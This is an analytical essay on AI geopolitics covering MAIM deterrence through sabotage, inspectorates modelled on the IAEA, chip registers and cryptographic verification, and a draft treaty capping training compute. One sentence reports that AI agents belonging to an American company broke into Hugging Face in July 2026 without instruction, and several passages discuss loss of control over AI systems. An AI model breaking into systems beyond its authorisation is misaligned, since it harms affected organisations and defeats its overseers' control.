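1. One state, say the United States, comes close to being the only one with a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it could dominate China. If it loses control, the system could threaten China along with everyone else. Beijing has reason to stop the project in both cases.
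2. Stopping it is relatively easy, because a large AI project depends on chips, electricity, cooling equipment, software and staff, and a saboteur can attack any of them.
3. American leaders know this, so they expect sabotage to ruin a bid for sole control before it pays off.
4. They therefore don't make the bid, and Chinese leaders hold back for the same reason.

The first step doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence would obey its owners, because the rival loses either way. That question divides most writers on the subject. People who want their country to win the race tend to assume that it would obey, and people who want to stop the race tend to assume that it wouldn't.

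Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not their governments recognise it. They use this claim to argue against proposals for an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a project would need huge, visible data centres, and they see no reason why China would let it proceed.

A state that wanted to stop a rival could take increasingly drastic measures. It would start with espionage to learn what the rival was building. Next would come covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the work so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the state could turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and then to missile strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably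 unnecessary. The most drastic measure would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They also propose ways to keep sabotage from escalating. Each side would make its escalation ladder known, so that the other doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Data centres would be built far from cities. Governments would also find ways, including inspections, to tell a dangerous project from one that only runs chatbots.

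Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. Another is nonproliferation, which deals with terrorists and other groups that the threat of sabotage would hardly deter. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Companies would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and would build in safeguards so that their models refuse to help with tasks such as designing a pathogen. The third part, competitiveness, is about how a country can stay strong without a monopoly. For example, the United States would make more drones. It would also make more of its own AI chips, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China might invade.

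The strategy permits nearly all AI development and forbids only a bid for dominance. Governments would find this easier to accept than a ban, but the forbidden activity would be much harder to recognise.

### What deterrence requires

To deter a government is to make it expect that some action would fail or cost too much. Theorists disagree about the details, but a deterrent threat generally needs five things:

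- a line that both sides recognise
- a way to detect a violation in time
- the ability to do enough damage
- a threat that the other side believes
- assurance that a state which holds back will not suffer anyway

Red lines are clearer in nuclear deterrence than in AI development. Nobody would mistake the destruction of a city for ordinary competition, but a bid for AI dominance happens by degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that carries out AI research without people, because it could improve extremely fast. Companies hand this research over to AI piece by piece, though, so China might place the line at half of the research while the United States placed it at nine-tenths.

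The two governments could agree on a figure, but Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a precise line lets an opponent come right up to it safely, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike binding themselves in advance. Mueller notes that in the past decade, American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats after someone crossed their red lines.

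Hardware is easier to detect than what it is being used for. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the volume, expects states to have a rough idea of how much computing power their rivals own. But a country can run a data centre abroad, and the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph, also let a project get more out of the chips it has.

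Spies could fill some of these gaps. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. This is bad for one part of the strategy, nonproliferation, but good for another, MAIM, since a government that can read a rival company's files is less likely to panic over a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Security strong enough to stop a criminal gang but too weak to stop Chinese intelligence would suit both parts, but it would be hard to build. Brundage would prefer stronger security on both sides, for much the same reason that each superpower wants the other's nuclear weapons to be secure.

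### How much sabotage would have to achieve

Under mutual assured destruction, an attacker faces losses far greater than anything it could win. Sabotage is a weaker deterrent because it mainly keeps a state from getting superintelligence, and a state whose project fails has lost only what it spent.

Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and that an attempt costs 10. The rival has a 60% chance of detecting the project in time, and a 70% chance of stopping it if it does. The attempt then fails 42% of the time, and on average it is worth

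0.58 × 100 − 10 = 48

The government will go ahead. Sabotage alone would deter it only if the chance of failure were above 90%. Otherwise the rival must threaten some further harm, *H*, whenever it detects the project. The attempt stops being worthwhile when

48 − 0.6*H* < 0, which means *H* > 80

The rival would therefore have to threaten harm nearly as large as the gain from superintelligence, which would again mean threatening something like war.

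Time helps the saboteur. If the project lasts long enough to give the rival five separate chances to find and stop it, each with the same odds, it gets through only

0.58⁵ ≈ 7%

of the time, which is no longer worth a cost of 10. With four chances it gets through about 11% of the time and is still barely worth trying. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since a project that stayed hidden once would probably stay hidden again. Still, the example suggests that sabotage deters a slow project much better than a sudden one. It would thus be least reliable in an intelligence explosion, the case that frightens Hendrycks and colleagues most.

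The 70% odds may also be too high. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is so large and varied that crippling it with physical attacks would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties. An attack on one company's data centre might put another American company in the lead. China's AI effort is more centralised, which may make it easier to disrupt than America's.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

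Suppose China believes that a successful attack would remove a 14% chance of American domination but create a 20% chance of nuclear war. It will hold back unless it considers domination worse than nuclear war. American leaders can make the same calculation, so they may not take the threat seriously. Fearon doubts that any lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A government that shares this doubt has less reason to risk a war over a data centre, which makes the problem worse for MAIM.

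Threats of smaller attacks are more credible because such attacks cost little and the attacker can hope to escape blame. Mueller writes that there must be some level below which an attack would have almost no chance of provoking a nuclear response, though neither side knows exactly where it is. But attacks small enough to deny may do little damage, and a saboteur who stays hidden gives no warning to anyone else. If hackers corrupt a training run, the engineers may blame a bug and try again.

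The ability to carry out a cyberattack is also harder to prove than the ability to launch a missile. China could prove that it was able to shut down an American data centre by doing so briefly, but the operators would then find the weakness and fix it. A government that wants to keep its best methods therefore has to hide them, which leaves its rival without proof that the threat is real.

The state that is behind may have the most believable threat. In a RAND commentary that Mueller cites in the volume, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr compare this state to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for a queen. If China attacked the leading American project and the United States damaged China's weaker one in return, China might still consider the exchange a success. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten more than retaliation in kind, but Mueller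 expects it to struggle to make that threat believable because carrying it out would mean escalating.

But the rook-for-queen trade would tempt China even if the United States had made no bid for dominance, so deterrence also depends on the last condition, assurance. A state will hold back only if it expects that doing so will make it safer. Under MAIM, the security dilemma gives it some reason to doubt this, because the means of sabotage look like preparations for war. A Chinese unit that broke into the software of American power stations so that it could sabotage a superintelligence project could use the same access in a war over Taiwan.

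One possible remedy is for the leading state to leave its own AI projects open to attack as a pledge of good behaviour. Mueller, who cites Hendrycks and colleagues for this option, is doubtful. Nuclear powers are vulnerable to each other because missile defence is difficult, not by choice. In the American AI industry, someone would have to create this vulnerability deliberately across several private companies, including some with spare data centres in different places, and doing so would also invite attacks from everyone else.

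Not every attack on an AI company comes from a rival state. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company, and nobody had told them to do it. When tensions are high, officials could easily mistake such an attack for the start of a foreign sabotage campaign, and the damage from that mistake could be large.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer all this by saying that they don't advocate attacks. They argue that governments already have a motive and some means to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, so the sensible course is to make the situation more predictable. That is partly fair, since declining to talk about sabotage wouldn't make it less likely. However, they also want states to expand their stock of cyberattacks for disabling AI projects. A government that followed this advice would change the situation as well as describe it, and its rival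 would notice.

### Why states seldom strike first

Preventive attacks have a mixed history. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Unlike China and the United States today, however, neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Mueller uses the term broadly enough to include cyberattacks, assassinations and the corruption of staff, and he thinks deterrence will usually work against the worst of them. Governments have always had many enemies, but wars between states have been unusual, especially in the past 80 years, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. He sees no clear reason why AI should change this unless leaders come to believe it makes the world much more dangerous. A 2025 article he wrote with Zachary Burdette and others, *Six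 Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, reaches a similar conclusion. He also allows that the winner of the race might be tempted to launch a preventive attack, using its new power to keep others from catching up, and cites a RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of such attacks.

This record suggests that leaders rarely start wars to stop a rival's weapons programme, so they will probably not start one to stop an AI programme whose dangers are less certain. That makes war less likely, but it also weakens MAIM as a deterrent, because most of the threats a rival would believe are of measures that would only slow a project down.

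MAIM also works only if leaders think superintelligence would be decisive, because otherwise no one would risk much to stop it. But leaders who think so have more reason to seek it themselves and to panic when a rival seems close. Mueller, by contrast, wants the leading country to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, but he admits that companies looking for investors will drown the government out.

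### Whether going faster would be safer

If a government is most likely to attack when it misjudges its rival, shortening the time in which it has to guess might help. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, makes this argument in the opening essay of the same volume. She sees the danger in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but nobody can tell how far the others have got. That uncertainty sharpens the security dilemma and can make striking early look sensible. She would therefore prefer rapid development that others can follow to long, secretive development.

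Kreps also thinks AGI could calm crises. She expects it to be most useful for forecasting, such as how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or how sanctions would hurt the country that imposed them. Washington and Beijing could run separate systems but test them on shared assumptions. They might then agree on what would probably happen next, even if they still wanted different things. She admits that the systems could make the same errors, and that officials might trust them too much.

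Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This doesn't support her case for speed very well, because most of the danger came after both sides had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, before the Korean War and thirteen years before the Cuban crisis. States might likewise still be guessing what each other's systems could do after AGI arrives.

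Her argument also depends on moderate openness. Rivals would need to see, for example, test results or the size of each other's computing projects. Kreps recognises that a state may suffer if it opens up while its rival stays closed. Her argument for speed is much weaker than her argument for openness, because a faster race would probably make states more afraid of being the only one to open up, and so might destroy the transparency that was meant to make speed safe.

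Brundage thinks haste is itself the problem. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if others did, and that outside experts used to have months to examine some models before release but by 2025 often had days or weeks. Brundage accepts that reviews are shorter partly because companies have become better at testing, but he notes that they kept releasing models with faults they could have found.

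He expects this competition to make four sorts of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war", named after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made the American stock market plunge within minutes. If two armed forces relied on AI to respond to threats, their systems could escalate a minor clash before any official understood what was happening. Another is an attack to stop a rival's AI programme, which Brundage calls preemptive war and Mueller would call preventive. The difference matters in law because a preemptive strike, against an imminent attack, may be legal, while a preventive one, against a distant threat, usually isn't. The other two are a catastrophic attack by a terrorist or state using AI, and loss of control over AI.

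Brundage finds the Cold War less reassuring than Mueller does. The superpowers took many years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. He thinks AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. His evidence about companies gives good reason to expect accidents but weaker reason to expect wars, because a firm that shortens its tests to beat a competitor risks much less than a president who orders an attack.

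Some of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. In 2025, Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Kreps is right, the ambiguous period will last decades. If Brundage is right, it is already short, and shortening it further would mostly take time away from safety work. Faster development would also deprive a saboteur of repeated chances, so a government that followed Kreps's advice would weaken MAIM even if it had fewer misunderstandings with its rival.

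### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mueller describes three kinds of measures a state can take to prevent an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack. He recommends a mixture, but some of the measures conflict, since a state can't protect a data centre well and also reassure rivals by leaving it vulnerable.

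RAND has since developed the protective approach into a fuller strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. In Cold War language, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to act. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

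Frelinger and Mueller would shield data centres, which is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, but they take different lessons from it. The nuclear rivalry was stable because each side protected the weapons it would retaliate with, for example by putting missiles in submarines, while its cities stayed exposed. MAIM treats data centres like those cities, since each side has to be able to destroy the other's.

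An advantage of their approach is that the United States could begin it alone, without having to trust or persuade China. Spare power supplies and backup sites threaten nobody, and neither do the better methods of identifying attackers that Mueller recommends in his earlier chapter. The obstacle is domestic, because companies bear most of the cost of this protection, and Mueller expects them to resist if they aren't convinced that they need it.

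In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also looks for an alternative to threats of preventive war, and combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. This requires more of governments than the rideout strategy. Mutual restraint depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing, so the approach has the same detection problem as MAIM. But a mistake would be less dangerous, because a government that wrongly suspects cheating may stop cooperating, whereas under MAIM it may attack.

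Resilience does much less to prevent loss of control. A hardened data centre with its own power supply is harder for China to sabotage, but it may also be harder for anyone, including its owners, to shut down in an emergency. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues at least gives rivals a reason to stop a project that is dangerous to everyone. If states protect their projects well enough to remove the threat of sabotage, they need another way to find out what is happening inside those projects, and someone with the authority to object.

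## An international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

Governments already let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, into some of their most sensitive industrial plants. The inspectors check that nobody diverts material from reactors and fuel factories to bombs. Under an "IAEA for AI", governments would tell the agency where their large data centres were and what they used them for, and its staff would check that nobody was training a forbidden model or running a permitted one without the agreed safeguards. A rival government would then have evidence about a project that it might otherwise sabotage on suspicion. The newsletter Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such checks would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other, and gives nuclear verification as the precedent.

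### What the agency does

The IAEA's main task comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. These states may still enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel as long as the agency can verify that the purpose is peaceful.

The process starts with a declaration, in which a state lists its nuclear facilities and the material at each one. The agency then keeps accounts, much as an auditor does with cash:

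material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90, it should have 510. If inspectors measure 505, five kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the gap could be a measurement error or most of the plutonium needed for one. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, take samples and leave cameras running between visits. If they can't resolve a discrepancy, the matter goes to the agency's board of 35 governments. The board can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

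Accounts of nuclear material cover only what a state declares. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later gained wider rights to look for undeclared sites in countries that accept an additional agreement.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's tools might guide AI governance. Accounting looks the easiest to adapt, with inspectors tracking chips instead of plutonium. But unlike plutonium, which does nothing in a sealed container, a chip in a sealed hall could be running almost any calculation.

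### Why states so rarely agree to inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states don't agree to end costly arms races because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals things that would help an enemy in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

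In their model, one state could arm and another wants to prevent it. In each round the first state can secretly spend *k* on a weapon, which it completes with probability *λ*. If it hasn't completed the weapon, inspectors notice the attempt with probability *τ*. A state caught cheating loses its reward for complying, which is worth at most *S*. Let *G* be how much better off it would be with the weapon than under punishment. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, it can be persuaded to comply if

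[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose, since the cheating is revealed either by the finished weapon or by inspectors, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

With invented values of 20 for *S*, 60 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 10% for *λ*, inspectors need about a 17% chance of detection in each round. If the state could finish the weapon faster, raising *λ* to 20%, they would need 44%. But better detection requires more access, and with enough access the inspecting state learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If that happens at a 30% chance of detection, a deal is possible when *λ* is 10% but not when it is 20%.

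Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections reveal nothing useful except whether the state is cheating, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This depends on inspectors being nearly certain of what they find, at little cost and without false alarms. Still, a way of checking AI without exposing other secrets would remove the main obstacle to a deal in their theory.

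In their most striking case, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers limited large warships in that period mainly because spies could count them. Most American-Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, so the nuclear precedent is less encouraging for inspection than Amodo suggests.

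The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arose in the rivalries that mattered most, though this figure doesn't show how many agreements it prevented. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, reports that domestic political events such as a change of leader can also make arms control possible by creating uncertainty.

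### The dead zone

Whether inspection reveals too much depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and doing so exposes more if the technology is widely used.

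| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements reached | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its serious verification problems.

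Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The technology is still open to inspection because it has few uses and is therefore separate from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concerns about the rest of their defences. They also saw a benefit in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack West Germany if it knew the country had no secret bomb programme.

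A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. Missiles became easier to tell apart from civilian rockets around 1970, when the superpowers started to put them in underground silos while civilian rockets stayed on open launch pads. Satellite technology moved into the dead zone, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the late 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators were arguing about whether the Space Shuttle was a weapon. The Reagan administration said that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would expose too much about American forces and industry.

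In a 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed". Inspectors would probably have to see a model's algorithms and training data, and how its owners used it.

This is a reasonable extension of their theory, but their evidence supports it only indirectly. The dead zone in the 2023 study contains five technologies. The study also left out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve weapons, and the 2025 chapter describes AI this way.

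### A reactor and a data centre

An inspector at a power reactor counts the fuel rods, checks the seals and compares what she finds with the operator's records. If she is also a spy, she learns about the reactor's condition and perhaps how to sabotage it, but nothing about the country's tanks or its banks' customers.

Her next visit is to a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. Two banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, and the army uses it to plan supply routes. An agreement forbids training any model above a certain size. She can count the chips and read the electricity meter, but she can't reliably tell from either whether the chips spent last night on supply planning or a forbidden training run. To find out, she needs to see the code, the data and the models, from which she would also learn which ports the army can't do without and what sort of payment gets past the banks' checks.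 Even a clean result would soon be out of date, because the operators could load other software an hour after she left, whereas most reactors have to be shut down for weeks to refuel.

An obvious remedy is to give the army a separate data centre. This makes the banks' data centre easier to inspect, but the rival government will mostly want to know what is happening in the army's data centre.

The example also shows that whether inspection can work depends heavily on what the agreement forbids. The dead-zone argument is most persuasive for a deal that permits civilian AI and limits military AI. A ban on superintelligence would apply to banks and armies alike, so the inspector would only need to know whether a very large training run was under way, not who was using the chips. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. Bomb material is produced slowly in a few large plants,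 but it could be assembled into bombs quickly on any of many military bases, so a ban on production needs much less intrusive inspection than a ban on assembly. A broader ban could therefore be easier to verify than a narrower one, though states would have to give up more and inspectors would still have access to buildings that hold other people's secrets.

### What inspectors could check

The main reply to Vaynman and Volpe is that large-scale computing needs specialised chips, in buildings whose electricity supply outsiders can observe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, builds on this point. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including developers who can split training across many small data centres, and armies and spy agencies that use AI for secret work.

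The report says that many AI agreements could be verified today, such as agreements to share knowledge about risks or pool resources. An AI inspectorate would mostly enforce rules on what data centres may compute, which can't yet be verified. According to the report, they should become verifiable with about five years of serious effort, but detailed limits on AI weapons would still be very hard to check.

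The methods available to an inspectorate are at very different stages.

**A register of chips** would follow each advanced chip from the factory to a data centre. This would need little new technology. Harack and colleagues list better tracking of chips and the machines that make them among the steps governments could take now. But no international register exists, and a new one would miss chips sold before it started unless governments traced them. The best gaming chips are also nearly as capable as specialised ones. Satellites, electricity records and spies could help find undeclared sites.

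Inspectors could start by counting the equipment in data centres, which is possible today. Confirming that the equipment is what it appears to be is much harder, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Methods for monitoring the hardware between visits still need research.

**Checks on what a chip computed** would reveal the least. Some of Nvidia's chips already support confidential computing, which lets organisations run a program on private data without showing the data to each other. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this with data from several organisations and code that all of them could inspect. Harack, the lead author of the Oxford report, says in *AI Verification* (2026) that this method is probably good enough for commercial models and ready for wide use. He wouldn't trust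 it with state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to keep out the United States or China.

For those secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a more elaborate procedure:

1. As the data centre works, trusted hardware produces a short string of characters from the code and data. The string reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
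2. The inspected state later takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. The string proves that nothing has changed.
3. The inspecting state brings its own test, which it may also keep secret. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a state that had seen the test could prepare a model to pass it.
4. The neutral data centre runs the test and tells both sides only the result.

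In the example of the banks and the army, the inspector would learn that no training run had exceeded the limit but would learn nothing about ports or payments. This is close to the condition under which Coe and Vaynman think a deal is always possible. But the procedure covers only chips connected to it. A chip in an undeclared warehouse produces no string, so the register and the inspections still matter.

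The strings could come from confidential computing or from devices attached to a data centre's network. Such devices might take only months to develop and install, and older factories could make them while both governments watched. Building new features into the chips would take years and might need the help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody knows how much the network devices would cost at scale, and how to build a neutral data centre is still a research problem.

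**Whistleblowing and staff interviews** could start sooner than most technical checks, though Harack and colleagues advise against relying on them alone. After the Gulf War, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. His defection shows how useful insiders can be, but inspectors cannot count on one coming forward. Whistleblowing would also probably reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones, since criticising the government is more dangerous in China.

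*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification and concludes that research must make significant progress before states can confidently check rules on large-scale AI. In April 2026, Harack still thought a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030, because the inspectorate might not be ready in time to prevent it.

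### Better algorithms and smaller sites

Suppose a dangerous model needs 50,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After five years, it would need about 1,600. An inspection threshold set for today's projects would then miss the model, and a lower threshold would bring many more buildings under inspection.

Suppose also that the agency can inspect 50 sites a month. Each site large enough to matter then has an 83% chance of a visit that month if there are 60 such sites, but only a 2.5% chance if there are 2,000. In the earlier example, inspectors needed at least a 17% chance of detection, or 44% if the state could finish its weapon sooner. Better algorithms make detection less likely, and they might well also raise the chance of detection the agreement needs, by letting the state finish sooner.

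Harack and colleagues allow for this by designing checks that could run automatically in small data centres as well as large ones. They also point out that AI will need hardware however efficient it becomes, but an inspectorate needs that hardware to be scarce or bulky enough to find. Chip-based verification is therefore most useful while dangerous systems still need enormous amounts of computing power, and it could delay the danger for less time than its supporters hope.

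### A cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe's own proposal focuses on how armed forces use AI. They want an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, much as silos made missiles different from space rockets. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. The model for the cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of civilian nuclear technology and impose stricter terms on outsiders.

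The chapter explains why companies would join in more practical terms than most writing on AI governance. Certified wood sells for more, and some large retailers accept only certified wood. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost it $600 million a year. Diamond companies benefit from a certification scheme that uses the customs services of 86 countries, a system no company could build itself. Armed forces are big customers, so they could make a common standard worth following.

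The proposal is much less convincing about cheating. A state with a secret weapon would leave off the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe would deal with this through regular audits of military AI, but they argue earlier that states won't accept that kind of inspection. In a footnote, they say the cartel is possible only if being first to AGI gives no state a massive advantage and a secret lead doesn't last long. Fearon might accept those conditions, but Aschenbrenner rejects them. The cartel would also do little about loss of control, because its rules on marking military systems wouldn't cover a civilian system that escaped its owners.

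### Certifying countries, or doing without a single agency

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested another approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies or models. To qualify, a country would need adequate rules and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with uncertified countries' AI, and might stop selling those countries advanced chips. Aviation works in a similar way, with an international body auditing the national authorities that regulate aircraft.

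The organisation would therefore learn far fewer secrets than an inspectorate. It would be most useful with a country that is careless about AI or lacks expertise, which would have a commercial reason to improve. It would be much less useful with a government that regulated its companies strictly while running its own secret project. The United States and China are also such large markets that few countries could afford to shut them out.

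Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison more completely in a 2025 article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They think the comparison raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. In the data centre example, a financial regulator would look at the banks' fraud software, and the defence ministry would set rules for the supply planner. Both bodies already exist and have legal powers, which is a considerable advantage. But neither would be responsible for a general-purpose model that another customer was training in the same building, which is the kind of model that most worries people who want an inspectorate.

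Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect effective governance to come from many overlapping institutions, which scholars call a regime complex. This fits Harack and colleagues' finding that some agreements are far easier to verify than others. Governments could start sharing information about risks now and delay rules on training until the technology to verify them was ready. But governments could also join only the institutions that required little of them, and a dangerous project might escape oversight because each institution thought another was responsible for it.

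### Research that rivals could share

Rivals can also work together on the tools before agreeing on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which research the United States and China could share without harming their security. Scientists already cooperate far more than governments do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers wrote the most AI safety papers with Americans, though most American work has no foreign co-author. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

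Sharing safety research has risks. Some of it also makes AI more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as better behaved. Joint work might help the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead. Testing whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons could reveal secrets, and one side could hide a flaw in equipment that both would later rely on.

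Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rival governments. They compare the risks of different areas but not the benefits, so "suitable" here means unlikely to do much harm. Joint work on verification has a clear benefit, since neither government would rely on a device that the other had designed alone. As a precedent, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which helped later arms control agreements.

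The equivalent for AI might be a small neutral data centre that engineers from both countries would build and then try to break into. It would cost little compared with an arms race, and it could begin before anyone agreed on a limit. But each government would probably save its best attacks for a real conflict, so a prototype that survived the test might still not be safe enough for an army's secrets.

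## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Many people who fear loss of control want an inspectorate to enforce a ban on building superintelligence. Signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for such a ban, include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Such different people could agree partly because the statement specifies no government, limit or penalty.

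Others have tried to supply those details. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) adapted parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention into a draft moratorium on dangerous AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think their draft's fifteen articles would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

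### What the draft forbids

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so their proposed treaty would limit things that inspectors can count, mainly the computation used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

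- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are well below the amount of compute companies already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could build their successors.

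Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building under constant monitoring. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Each country would penalise researchers who broke the rules, and American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work in the restricted fields. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

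A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate monitoring, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council makes every decision by consensus, including amendments, which bind all other members. A member may withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

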